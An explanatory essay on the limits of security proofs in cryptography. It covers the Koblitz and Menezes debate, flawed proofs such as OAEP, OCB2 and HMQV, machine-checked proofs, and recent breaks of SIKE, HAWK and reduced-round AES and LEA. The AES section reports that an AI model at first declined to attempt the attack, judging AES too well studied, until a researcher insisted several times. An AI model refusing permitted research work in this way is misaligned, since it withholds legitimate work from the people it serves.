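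An assumption can be false, especially if it is new and few people have tried to refute it. The proof can contain an error, depend on an algorithm that nobody can find, or have such a large tightness gap that it guarantees nothing at realistic key sizes. People can also misinterpret a correct theorem. Two decades before the retrospective, Victor Shoup wrote that a reduction leaves the adversary only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period." Koblitz and Menezes reply that this claim has repeatedly turned out to be false.

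In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich objected that Koblitz and Menezes blamed proofs for the faults of definitions. Suppose someone defines encryption as secure if nobody can work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted provably meets this definition, so the definition needs to be improved. Goldreich thinks precise definitions matter more in cryptography than in any other discipline, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer did not expect.

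He is right about where the fault lies in such cases, and Koblitz and Menezes's own list separates definitions from proofs. But the lottery attack succeeds against a precise, careful definition that cryptographers had long accepted. Rigour helps people check whether a scheme meets a definition, but it is much less help in noticing that the definition leaves something out. Barak admitted in his letter that cryptography has "an inherent difficulty" in choosing what to prove.

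### Errors in published proofs

Koblitz and Menezes's first major example of an erroneous proof is the 1994 proof for OAEP, a padding scheme for RSA. OAEP scrambles the message with random bits to produce two strings, then applies a function such as RSA to the pair. Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP has a certain security property when used with any such function that is hard to invert. For seven years people believed that this property implied full resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks.

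Shoup showed that it does not. He described a hypothetical function that is hard to invert as a whole but leaves s readable, and that lets anyone who sees the encrypted t flip chosen bits of t without decrypting it. An adversary could then flip some bits of the message by changing s, adjust t to match, ask for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, and work out the original message. RSA does not behave like this function. In 2001 Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, so the standard survived, although their reduction is looser.

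In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, which encrypts and authenticates messages in one operation, with a security proof. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. OCB2 disguises each input to its block cipher with a different mask, and the proof treats the masked inputs as unrelated. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a case in which two masked inputs are equal. If the adversary gets the sender to encrypt a suitable two-block message, the string that hides the second block is also the correct authentication tag for a different, one-block message. The adversary knows the second block and its ciphertext, so it can XOR them to get the tag and forge the one-block message.

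Another error was in a proof about a shortcut for checking a batch of RSA signatures. The proof tacitly assumed that all the messages were different, but the definition allowed repeats. Instead of checking each signature, the verifier multiplies them all together, raises the product to the power e, and compares the result with the product of the message hashes. With N = 55 and e = 3, for example, 2 is a valid signature on a message with hash 8. An adversary who wants to slip in an unsigned message with hash 7 can multiply the genuine signature by 7 to get 14, and add three copies of the new message, each with the "signature" 1. The product of the signatures, cubed, is then 14³ = 2,744, and the product of the hashes is 8 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,744, so the batch passes.

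The retrospective includes a table of ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance. Seven of them first appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences. Going by the dates in the table, the median time from a proof to the paper exposing its error was between seven and eight years. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, put their proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read, and get little credit for checking other people's work. The field's main online archive received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018.

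Bellare and Rogaway, two of the leading advocates of proofs, were worried too. They wrote in 2006 that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that "our field may be approaching a crisis of rigor." They recommended writing a proof as a series of small changes to a program, so that readers could check each step. They used this method in the same paper to prove a result about triple encryption, but three years later Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer found an error in that proof.

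In his letter, Goldreich called flawed proofs "unfortunate (and rare)" and took them as a reason to verify proofs more carefully. Koblitz and Menezes would agree with that, but they complain that cryptographers reject protocols for lacking proofs and then treat errors in proofs as unimportant.

### HMQV and the missing check

Menezes had a personal stake in one of the ten cases, which concerned his own protocol, MQV. It lets two parties agree on a key and authenticate each other with only about 25% more computation than the basic Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the US National Security Agency had chosen it to protect government information. Krawczyk (2005), in *HMQV*, tried to prove MQV secure but instead found several attacks on it in his model, so he designed a variant, HMQV, with a proof. He left out MQV's step for ensuring that the number received from the other party belongs to the right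 group, because his proof did not seem to need it.

The step protects against numbers with very few distinct powers. Modulo 31, for example, the only powers of 5 are 5, 25 and 1. If a device raises 5 to a secret exponent, the result reveals the remainder when the exponent is divided by 3. Other such numbers reveal the remainders for other small divisors, and an adversary with enough remainders can reconstruct the exponent. In HMQV the exponent is x + d × a, where a is the device's long-term private key, x is a secret it uses only once, and d is public. An adversary who also learns the one-time secrets can therefore work out the private key a.

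*Another look at HMQV* (Menezes, 2005) presented attacks that recovered a victim's private key, along with a patched version of HMQV that was no faster than MQV. Krawczyk replied in a preface to his paper. He conceded that the proof of one lemma relied on an unstated assumption that the number received was in the right group, but pointed out that the proof for the main protocol was correct without checking this, as long as the one-time secrets did not leak. The version that sends only one message always needs the check. The main theorem therefore still held, but only if one-time secrets did not leak, and Krawczyk had called resistance to such leaks "a prime security concern" and advertised it as a feature of HMQV.

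In his letter, Krawczyk praises "proof-driven design", in which designers use what they learn from a proof to remove safety margins they had added for lack of confidence. Barak, in his, cites HMQV as an example of careful definitions leading to better protocols. Koblitz and Menezes, however, think designers should keep such margins because they may stop attacks that the security definition leaves out. For example, the standard definition does not require signers to include their public key in the message, but if signature standards had required it, Bob could not have claimed Alice's lottery ticket.

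The attempt at a proof did improve on MQV by exposing weaknesses that its designers had missed or underestimated. But Koblitz and Menezes make the stronger argument about safety margins. A proof can show that a step is unnecessary only for the attacks in its model, and only if the proof is correct. In this case, a check requiring little computation would have protected against both attacks outside the model and errors in the proof.

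### The NMAC dispute

The most technical dispute was about a theorem that nobody has refuted. HMAC, a message authentication code used in TLS and many other protocols, is a practical version of a scheme called NMAC. NMAC starts with a secret key of c bits and mixes in the message one block at a time, using the compression function f from a hash function such as MD5 (c = 128) or SHA-1 (c = 160). It then applies f once more with a second secret key to produce the tag.

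The original proof from 1996 assumed that collisions were hard to find, which became doubtful for MD5 after Wang's attack. In 2006 Bellare published a proof that assumed only that f with a secret key is hard to distinguish from a random function. If the adversary sees tags for q messages of r blocks each, the main term in his bound on its advantage is roughly

q² × r × ε,

where ε is the best advantage that any algorithm can achieve against f in about the time it takes to process one message.

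Bellare assumed that the best such algorithm guesses keys. In the available time it can try about r of the 2^c keys, so ε is about r/2^c. The bound reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, when q is about 2^(c/2)/r. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks, this happens at about 2^44 messages with MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1.

In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that ε covers every algorithm that exists mathematically, including ones that nobody could find. For any input y, the fifth bit of f's output will be 1 for slightly more or less than half of the 2^c keys, as in a long series of coin tosses. The difference from half is typically a fraction of about 2^(−c/2). One input, y₀, has the largest share of 1s. A program with y₀ built in can query the function at y₀ and guess that the function is f if the fifth bit is 1. This takes almost no time and has an advantage of at least about 2^(−c/2), which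 is 2^−64 for MD5, compared with about 2^−128 for guessing a single key.

Finding y₀ would be hopelessly expensive, but ε counts only the time the program takes to run. With ε = 2^(−c/2), the bound reaches 1 at

q = 2^(c/4)/√r.

The guarantee falls from 2^44 to 2^22 messages with MD5, and from 2^60 to 2^30 with SHA-1. A busy server could send 2^22 messages, about four million, in a day.

Koblitz and Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw" in the proof. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collected the reactions. Yehuda Lindell, whose Bluetooth proof they had also criticised, wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", because the theorem was correct in the non-uniform model. That model allows algorithms with built-in advice that may be infeasible to find. After Bellare objected, Koblitz and Menezes changed "flaw" to "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint". Bellare told Koblitz by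 email that he had assumed readers would know that exact security bounds are non-uniform.

Theorists often prefer this model because it gives a stronger conclusion: even an adversary with ideal advice cannot break the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes answer that it also requires a stronger assumption. Bellare's theorem now requires f to resist algorithms with ideal advice, and years of failed attacks are weak evidence of such resistance because cryptanalysts can only try algorithms they can find. Bernstein also traces the problem to the definition of ε, and notes that Bellare and Rogaway had used that kind of measure in a conjecture about AES. The one-bit test contradicts that conjecture as well.

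Bellare's theorem is true, but the security figures he drew from it do not follow. Because the error was in how he interpreted the theorem, the defenders were right to object to the word "flaw". The error was still serious, since Bellare had spent years persuading cryptographers to state exact guarantees that engineers could use, but it did not make HMAC any easier to attack. In 2014 Gaži and two colleagues published a new proof for NMAC that avoids the problem by constructing its algorithm explicitly.

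### Proofs with large tightness gaps

A proof can also be correct and properly understood, yet guarantee nothing for the parameter sizes used in practice. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n, a product of two large primes, and outputting the last few bits of each result. A reduction shows that distinguishing these bits from random ones is as hard as factoring n. In the asymptotic version, the number of bits that can safely be output per squaring grows in proportion to log log n. For a 768-bit n, log₂ log₂ n is about 9.6, and some writers concluded that it was safe to output 9 bits per squaring.

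Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into the two exact versions of the theorem. One version guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time was below a huge negative number. In the other, the limit was 2 to a large negative power. Every real adversary takes longer than that, so neither version gives any assurance at that size, though the generator may still be secure.

QUAD, a stream cipher from 2006, had a security proof that relied on a loose reduction from the problem of solving many simultaneous quadratic equations. Its designers reported speeds for three choices of parameters. Other researchers then broke the cipher for one choice, solved the underlying equations for another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third.

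In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård accepts that loose reductions don't help in choosing key sizes but argues that they are still useful. If the old RSA padding had come with even a loose reduction from RSA, any efficient attack on the encryption would also have inverted RSA, so Bleichenbacher's attack, which broke the encryption without inverting RSA, could not have existed. Damgård notes that in practice design errors usually lead to attacks of this kind. He adds that a reduction's looseness may reflect only the limits of the best known proof, as Coron's improved reduction for Full Domain Hash illustrates.

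This is a good reply, but it depends on the word "efficient", which refers to how an attack's running time grows as keys get longer. MQDSS, a signature scheme in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography, had an asymptotic reduction from the problem of solving quadratic equations. Its designers chose its parameters from the fastest known ways to solve the equations and claimed 128 bits of security. In August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 steps without solving any equations.

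An MQDSS signature consists of many rounds, each with two random challenges, and a forger can cheat in a round by guessing either challenge correctly. Kales and Zaverucha's forger searches for a hash output that matches its guesses for the first challenge in some of the rounds, then for another that matches its guesses for the second challenge in the rest. The work for the two searches adds up instead of multiplying. Damgård says a reduction prevents attacks that bypass the hard problem, as this one does, but the attack doesn't contradict the theorem because the work it requires still grows exponentially. More rounds would restore the lost security but make signatures longer.

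Koblitz and Menezes don't claim that a tight proof always means a better system. In one case they studied, a tight proof exists if all users share the same elliptic curve but not if each user picks a different one, although nobody would expect sharing a curve to make private keys safer. When a proof is far from tight, they recommend assuming the worst until someone explains the gap.

### What they grant to proofs

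Koblitz and Menezes say they do not oppose proofs in cryptography. In their view, a proof makes designers precise and systematic and rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on others. If a designer gets stuck constructing a reduction, the obstacle may point to a real weakness.

Koblitz and Menezes object to the word "proof", which suggests complete certainty to non-specialists and intimidates them, because people do not expect to read or question a technical proof. A company told that a protocol has been proved secure may see no reason to examine it further. They prefer "argument", because any educated person can try to follow an argument and may reasonably doubt it.

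Koblitz and Menezes's opponents also dislike the term "provable security". Goldreich calls it inappropriate because a scientist shouldn't claim that a system is secure without being able to establish it, so "provable" adds nothing. Damgård finds the term misleading and prefers "security reduction".

The two sides disagree more deeply about the alternative to security proofs. Wigderson writes in his letter that the unexpected nature of attacks "almost precludes testing", which makes cryptographers depend more on clear models and theorems. Krawczyk goes further and says there can be no empirical evidence for the security of a design. *Another Look at Provable Security* (Menezes, 2012), the abstract of an invited talk at Eurocrypt, instead emphasises the continuing importance of "old-fashioned cryptanalysis" and sound engineering.

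Krawczyk's claim can't be right as it stands, because the hardness assumption in his own HMQV theorem rests on empirical evidence, namely that attempts to refute it have failed. The retrospective also quotes Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot's point that a proof can't establish that attacks on a real system are infeasible either, since it concerns a mathematical system.

### How good their evidence is

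Koblitz and Menezes collected failures, which isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Their retrospective cites errors in the proofs for more than fifty schemes or types of scheme. The online archive received 1,251 papers in 2018 alone. Many of these contain no security proof, but fifty errors over about twenty-five years would still be a small share of the total. Barak's letter accuses Koblitz of generalising from "a handful of anecdotes".

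On the other hand, the known errors are only those that somebody looked for and found. Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute and his co-authors found errors in about a dozen proofs, so a few more people doing this work would probably find many more. To estimate the true error rate, researchers would have to check every proof in a fair sample, such as all the proofs from one year of a conference.

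Many of the errors did little damage. In several of Nandi's cases, including the authentication code EMAC, a repaired or new proof could establish the same claim. For the closely related CBC-MAC, the corrected proof gave a weaker bound. Tetsu Iwata and two colleagues found an error in the proof for GCM, the encryption method that protects much of the web, and gave a correct proof of a somewhat weaker guarantee. But two of the encryption schemes that Nandi's group examined, XLS and PAE, were completely insecure.

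Neither side provides the most important comparison, which is how often schemes with and without proofs have failed. Goldreich asserts in a footnote that schemes designed by intuition have failed "way more often" than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but he gives no figures. He may well be right, given how many ciphers and paddings without proofs simple attacks have broken. Koblitz and Menezes's evidence shows that a published proof, even one by leading researchers, should not be taken as correct until others have checked it, but it does not show that designers would do better without proofs.

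### Machine-checked proofs

Many errors may survive because nobody has time to check long proofs, and the obvious remedy is to have a computer check them. In an early attempt, Bruno Blanchet and David Pointcheval announced at Crypto 2006 that their program had proved the security of Full Domain Hash. Koblitz found that the 14,800-line program had formalised an intuitive argument without giving a real reduction. It never simulated the forger's requests for hashes and signatures, although this simulation is the main idea of the original proof.

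Barthe describes two later tools that do much more, CertiCrypt and its successor EasyCrypt. The user writes the scheme and the security game as programs that make random choices, then transforms the game step by step into an attack on the hard problem. For each step, the tool checks a proof that the two versions behave identically, or that they differ only if some unlikely event occurs, and it tracks the probabilities. In the proof for Full Domain Hash, for instance, the user would have to justify replacing a random hash value with r^e mod N.

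Researchers have used these and similar tools to check proofs for HMAC, OAEP and a protocol in Amazon's key management service. For OAEP, José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues extended the theorem to assembly code and checked that the compiler had not introduced branches that would leak secrets through timing.

In 2021, Koblitz and Menezes still doubted that machine-checked proofs would take less human effort than well-written ordinary ones, and that cryptographers would widely adopt the tools for producing them. The first doubt is now much weaker. In 2026, AI agents can turn very large mathematical proofs into machine-checked form within weeks, and most security proofs are far shorter. The effort required is no longer a good reason to publish an important security proof without machine checking.

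Machine checking almost completely eliminates one of the five failures, errors in the proof. A proof assistant would have rejected the step where the batch-checking proof assumed that all messages were different, as well as the faulty step in the OCB2 proof. Users must still place some trust in the tool. EasyCrypt, for example, has built-in rules of reasoning that are not derived from a formal account of how programs run.

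Machine checking does not fix the other problems with proofs that Koblitz and Menezes list. A checker would accept Bellare's NMAC theorem, because the theorem is true. It can confirm the size of a tightness gap and, with some tools, the running time of the reduction. This makes both harder to overlook, but someone still has to find a better reduction.

Machine checking can partly make up for a faulty description if the theorem covers the code that people run. A proof about Bluetooth's real code would have had to account for the missing y-coordinates. But when Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues verified a TLS 1.2 implementation of about 5,000 lines, their theorem did not cover timing attacks, and they had not optimised the code for everyday use.

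A proof checker can't catch the remaining failures. It accepts the assumptions and the user's definition as given, and it has no control over how a company describes the theorem to its customers. An AI agent could produce a correct machine-checked proof that the lottery's signatures are unforgeable, and Bob could still collect Alice's winnings if the definition of unforgeability doesn't rule out his attack.

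## Hardness assumptions and idealised models that failed, 2022 to 2026

A proof checker can confirm that a scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard, but people still have to judge whether the problem is hard. Several of those judgements turned out to be wrong between 2022 and 2026, and an AI model overturned some of them.

### Assumptions that few people test

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which mathematicians had studied long before anyone used it in cryptography. Many later schemes rely on problems that their designers invented to complete a proof. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, called for a way to sort safe assumptions from unsafe ones, and argued that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports. Otherwise, they warned, cryptographers could reach an absurd position where "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself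 is secure".

Koblitz and Menezes point out that cryptanalysts have little reason to study such problems. A reduction usually works in only one direction, so solving the problem might not break the scheme. After an analyst spends a year solving it, the designers may publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, making that work irrelevant.

Koblitz and Menezes list eleven cases in which analysts found an assumption to be false or much weaker than its proposers had thought. In one, the designers of an encryption scheme claimed at least 80 bits of security, but attackers recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another.

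Several of the eleven are "one-more" problems, in which the adversary gets help with some instances of a problem and must then solve one more than it had help with. Forging a signature is such a task, because the adversary sees some signatures and has to produce another. This makes one-more assumptions convenient for proofs, but it is hard to tell how much the help benefits the adversary. In 2020 Dan Boneh and two colleagues based a protocol on a new one-more problem, and the next year other researchers found a fast way to solve it and break the protocol.

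### SIKE

A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2016 NIST, the US standards institute that had run the AES competition, asked cryptographers to propose replacements. One candidate was SIKE, a key-agreement method with unusually short public keys.

SIKE used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that respect the rule for adding points. Each user picked a secret isogeny from a standard starting curve and published the curve where it ended. Finding the isogeny from those two curves alone still seems hard. But to combine their secrets, two users also had to publish where their isogenies sent certain agreed points. The security proof therefore relied on the assumption that the isogeny was hard to find even with this extra information.

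Some researchers were suspicious of the extra points, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used them to break variants of the scheme with unusual parameters. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used them to break SIKE. In their method, the attacker guesses one step of the secret isogeny and uses the published points to join two curves into a surface. If the guess is right, a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that a certain chain of maps from this surface ends in a surface that splits back into two curves. Wrong guesses almost never produce a split, so the attacker can confirm the secret one step at a time. Their program recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core.

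The assumption was then eleven years old, and Kani's theorem was twenty-five. Cryptographers had studied the problem for years, but probably few of them knew the geometry used to solve it. As with Merkle and Hellman's knapsacks, the attack broke only the special version of the problem that the scheme needed, not the general problem. Isogeny schemes that don't publish such points were unaffected.

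### How HAWK works

NIST's main choices for quantum-resistant signatures included lattice-based schemes. In 2022 it asked for more proposals, and one of them was another lattice scheme, HAWK, which had signatures of only 555 bytes and ran well on small chips. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round, and The Hacker News reports that HAWK was the only lattice-based one.

A lattice consists of all the points one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, called a basis. HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and disguises it. Suppose the signer's secret basis is a = (2, 5) and b = (1, 3). The signer publishes the squared lengths of the two vectors, 29 and 10, and their inner product, 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. Anyone can then calculate the squared length of any combination xa + yb as

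29x² + 34xy + 10y².

The grid contains vectors of length 1 that point along its axes. An attacker who finds the combinations that produce them can construct an equivalent private key. Here x = 3 and y = −5 gives 1, because 3a − 5b = (1, 0). Such a combination is easy to find in two dimensions, but the time needed to find the shortest vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. HAWK builds its basis from polynomials with n coefficients, which gives a lattice with 2n dimensions, or 1,024 for HAWK-512.

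To sign a message, the signer hashes it to a string of bits and finds a short vector whose x and y are odd where the bits are 1 and even where they are 0. If the hash is 1, 1, x = 3 and y = −5 is a valid choice. Someone without the secret basis might try x = 1 and y = 1, but that vector is too long, with a squared length of 73. The real signer picks at random from many short vectors.

Each signature therefore reveals a short vector, and a forger has to find a new one. HAWK's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), includes a proof that any forger could be used to solve the one-more shortest vector problem. In this problem, the adversary has the public key and a supply of random short vectors, and must find another that does not follow from them trivially, for example by reversing the sign of a supplied vector. This is very close to the forger's own task. The main difference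 is that a forger's vector also has to match the hash of a message.

### The assumption breaks and the designers amend it

In 2024 Hengyi Luo and three colleagues found an easy way to win the one-more game. With the toy key above, their method replaces the vector (x, y) with

(17x + 10y, −29x − 17y).

This turns (3, −5) into (1, −2), which also has squared length 1. In the grid's hidden coordinates, the change is a quarter turn, from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The adversary can't see those coordinates but can still compute the turn, because the formula uses only the public numbers 29, 17 and 10. The adversary can therefore turn any supplied vector into a new one of the same length.

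Luo's method did not break HAWK. The new vector has an odd x and an even y, so it could serve as a signature only for a message whose hash is 1, 0. With 1,024 bits to match, the adversary has no realistic hope of finding one. Bos and colleagues added the quarter turn to the list of moves that don't count and repaired the proof, which is almost as strong as the original. Koblitz and Menezes had described this pattern years earlier.

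The specification also acknowledges that the one-more problem is trivial at the chosen key sizes, because the first vector of the secret basis is already short enough to count as a solution. An adversary can submit x = 1 and y = 0 without looking at any samples. Longer secret vectors would have prevented this but made public keys larger, so Bos and colleagues accepted that their reduction was "vacuous". They used it as evidence that the design was sound, but they chose the key sizes by estimating how much computation known attacks would need, so confidence in HAWK's actual parameters was entirely heuristic even though the reduction was correct.

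### A theorem about what an attacker would need

HAWK also assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. An automorphism, or symmetry, of a lattice maps it onto itself and preserves all lengths. Anyone can already compute a few symmetries of HAWK's lattice, including the quarter turn. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew one other symmetry could find the private key much more easily, by searching a lattice of at most half the dimension. This would halve HAWK's bits of security.

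The toy key shows why. The grid is symmetric under a reflection that reverses the sign of the second coordinate. For this key, the reflection replaces (x, y) with

(11x + 6y, −20x − 11y).

An attacker who knew this formula could look for vectors that the reflection leaves unchanged. These vectors satisfy 11x + 6y = x, or 10x + 6y = 0, and the smallest nonzero whole-number solution is x = 3 and y = −5. This finds a secret vector by solving one equation instead of searching in two dimensions. The quarter turn doesn't help the attacker, because it leaves only the zero vector unchanged.

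The grid's reflections were well known, but van Gent and Pulles had no efficient way to express one in terms of x and y without knowing a and b. They wrote that their work did not affect the security of HAWK, which Pulles had helped design. They also offered some reassurance about the amended one-more assumption, since plausibly no other easily computed symmetries would break it.

### Claude finds the symmetry

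In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model developed by Anthropic, found a way to compute a reflection from HAWK's public key. In the hidden coordinates, this reflection reverses the sign of every second coefficient of HAWK's polynomials. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the method. The numbers that specify the reflection satisfy linear equations whose coefficients an attacker can calculate from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and the reflection is one of its shortest vectors. The attacker searches this lattice for the reflection, then uses van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the secret key.

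Lattice attacks repeatedly search for the shortest vector in a smaller block of dimensions, and the size of the block largely determines the cost. The new attack makes the blocks much smaller:

| Version | Block size before | Block size after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

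The attack estimates for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 count logic operations, while those for HAWK-256 use a simpler measure. The new estimates for the two larger versions are also conservative, because they come from a proof that the attack always works. Using the estimation methods of HAWK's designers, Straznickas and Weis get about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024, close to the halving that van Gent and Pulles predicted.

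HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a target for cryptanalysts. Straznickas and Weis's program recovered working keys for it in a few hours on one 96-core server. Attacking the versions meant for real use would still take far too much computation to be practical. But NIST wanted schemes at even its lowest security level to be as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimates would take about 2^143 operations, and HAWK-512 no longer came close to that.

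Anthropic reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually convinced the first.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process the next day. They could have restored its security by doubling the parameters, but HAWK would then have lost the small size and speed that made it attractive.

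The reduction from forgery to the one-more problem still holds after the attack. Anyone who recovers a private key can forge signatures and therefore solve the one-more problem, so the attack made both tasks easier. Earlier theoretical work by Van Gent and Pulles had identified exactly what an attacker was missing, and NIST's report on the second round had encouraged more work on key recovery for the kind of polynomials HAWK uses. Even so, experts examined HAWK for two years without finding the reflection. According to Straznickas and Weis, all the earlier attacks they knew of had used only one of the three suitable symmetries of those polynomials, and the successful attack used a different one.

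A different proof about HAWK turned out to be wrong. The designers had cited a 2024 analysis to claim that HAWK resists attacks like Bob's theft of Alice's lottery prize, in which the adversary registers its own public key. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) found public keys under which an all-zero signature is valid for almost any message. Parts of the proof relied on an unstated assumption that the adversary's key had the properties of an honestly generated one. HAWK's verification procedure barely checked this, so the error resembles the one that undermined HMQV.

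### The attack on seven-round AES

Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds worked from both ends of the cipher. The attacker computed a large table of possible intermediate values in advance, then worked from the observed messages to find a match. One stage required trying 256 values of an unknown quantity and looking up each one.

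Claude Mythos Preview found a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. Differential cryptanalysis uses a simpler version of this idea, in which key bits cancel out of a difference. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on the measure.

The attack is still impractical. It needs about 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take a device encrypting a trillion blocks a second more than a trillion years to produce. It also doesn't extend to an eighth round, so the full cipher keeps its three-round security margin.

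The HAWK attack was much easier to verify than the AES attack, because anyone can run the program and check that the recovered key signs messages. The AES attack is impossible to run in full, so Anthropic's researchers tested its components separately and ran the whole method only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. The model devised the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The model had initially declined to try, on the grounds that AES was too thoroughly studied, and a researcher had to insist several times.

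### Which designs AI threatens most

AI cryptanalysis is probably a bigger threat to public-key schemes than to symmetric ciphers. A public-key scheme needs an operation that is easy to perform but hard to reverse without a secret. The few such operations that cryptographers have found all come from mathematical structures that an attacker may be able to exploit. The HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a thorough search through ways to combine known results. The designer of a symmetric cipher, by contrast, can keep mixing simple operations until little usable structure remains.

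The newer public-key assumptions, especially those based on lattices and error-correcting codes, are the most exposed because few people have ever worked on them. Lattices and codes are also the basis of the schemes replacing RSA and elliptic curves. The HAWK attack does not apply to the lattice schemes that NIST has standardised. If other new schemes have similar flaws, now is a relatively good time to find them, since many organisations have not yet switched.

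Symmetric ciphers that researchers have studied less than AES may also be vulnerable. LEA is an international standard for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, which made it impractical. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. This still leaves a margin of 11 rounds. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models. The Hacker News reports that each of the five models they tested broke between six and twelve full-strength schemes.

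### The dispute over random oracles

Some proofs depend on an idealised component as well as a hardness assumption. The most common is the random oracle, which stands in for a hash function. Cryptographers know this premise is false, because no real hash function is random, but they disagree about whether that matters.

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. For example, one can modify a signature scheme so that the signer runs each message as a computer program, with the message's own text as the input. If the output equals the hash of the message, the signer reveals the private key. Otherwise the signer signs as usual. With a random oracle, the adversary has no realistic chance of writing a program that predicts the hash. With a real hash function, the adversary submits the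 function's published code as the message and receives the key.

Koblitz and Menezes, who criticise many other features of security proofs, defend random oracles because nobody would design a signature scheme like that. They wrote that two decades of effort had produced only contrived failures, in protocols that violated obvious cryptographic principles. They also think avoiding random oracles can do harm. The signature scheme that lets Bob easily claim Alice's lottery ticket was designed specifically to have a proof without them, while ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack. In other cases, designers replaced the random oracle with an obscure new hardness assumption and described their scheme as secure under "standard" assumptions.

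### A proof of a false statement

In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov) presented an attack on a type of proof system that researchers had designed for real use and at least one company had deployed. The attack made it harder to defend the claim that only contrived protocols fail.

These systems let someone prove that they ran a long computation correctly, so that others don't have to repeat it. In the interactive version, the prover states the result and a verifier responds with random challenges, which a dishonest prover will almost certainly fail. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover instead calculate each challenge by hashing everything stated so far. Changing a statement to suit the challenge then changes the challenge, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Cryptographers can prove that this is secure if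 the hash function is a random oracle.

The attack applies to a system based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The computation is written as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. Suppose the circuit outputs two numbers. The verifier takes the straight line whose height is the first number at 0 and the second at 1, and checks its height at a random point r. If the prover has claimed the wrong output, the claimed line differs from the true line, so they cross at no more than one point. The chance that r is that point is negligible.

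Khovratovich and colleagues built a circuit that outputs γ and γ − 1 for some number γ. The two outputs can never both be 0, but the dishonest prover claims that both are. The claimed line is 0 everywhere and the true line is γ − X, so they cross at X = γ. The prover therefore needs the challenge r to equal γ.

With the Fiat-Shamir method, r is the hash of a short digest that identifies the circuit, the claimed output, and a value that commits the prover to a secret input. The attackers' circuit calculates the same hash and uses it as γ. The circuit cannot contain its own digest, because adding it would change the digest, so the prover supplies the digest as the secret input. If the hash is 37, for example, the circuit outputs 37 and 36, so the true line has height 37 − X. At the challenge point 37 its height is 0, as the prover claimed. The rest of the protocol checks only that height. Since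 it is correct, the prover can answer every remaining question honestly.

The attack works with any hash function that the circuit can compute, so choosing a better one does not help. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to convert almost any circuit into another that computes the same function but allows a proof of a false output. Someone who tested only the circuit's behaviour would not notice the difference.

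The attack works only if the proof system allows circuits deep enough to calculate the hash and the commitment, and in the basic version the adversary chooses the circuit. Systems that prove only simple, fixed computations seem to be safe. Polyhedra, the company whose deployed system was affected, added countermeasures after the researchers contacted it. One approach is to restrict the circuits so that they can't calculate the hash function, but nobody has proved that this is enough. Circuits that contain the hash function are common because developers often want to prove that they have checked an earlier proof.

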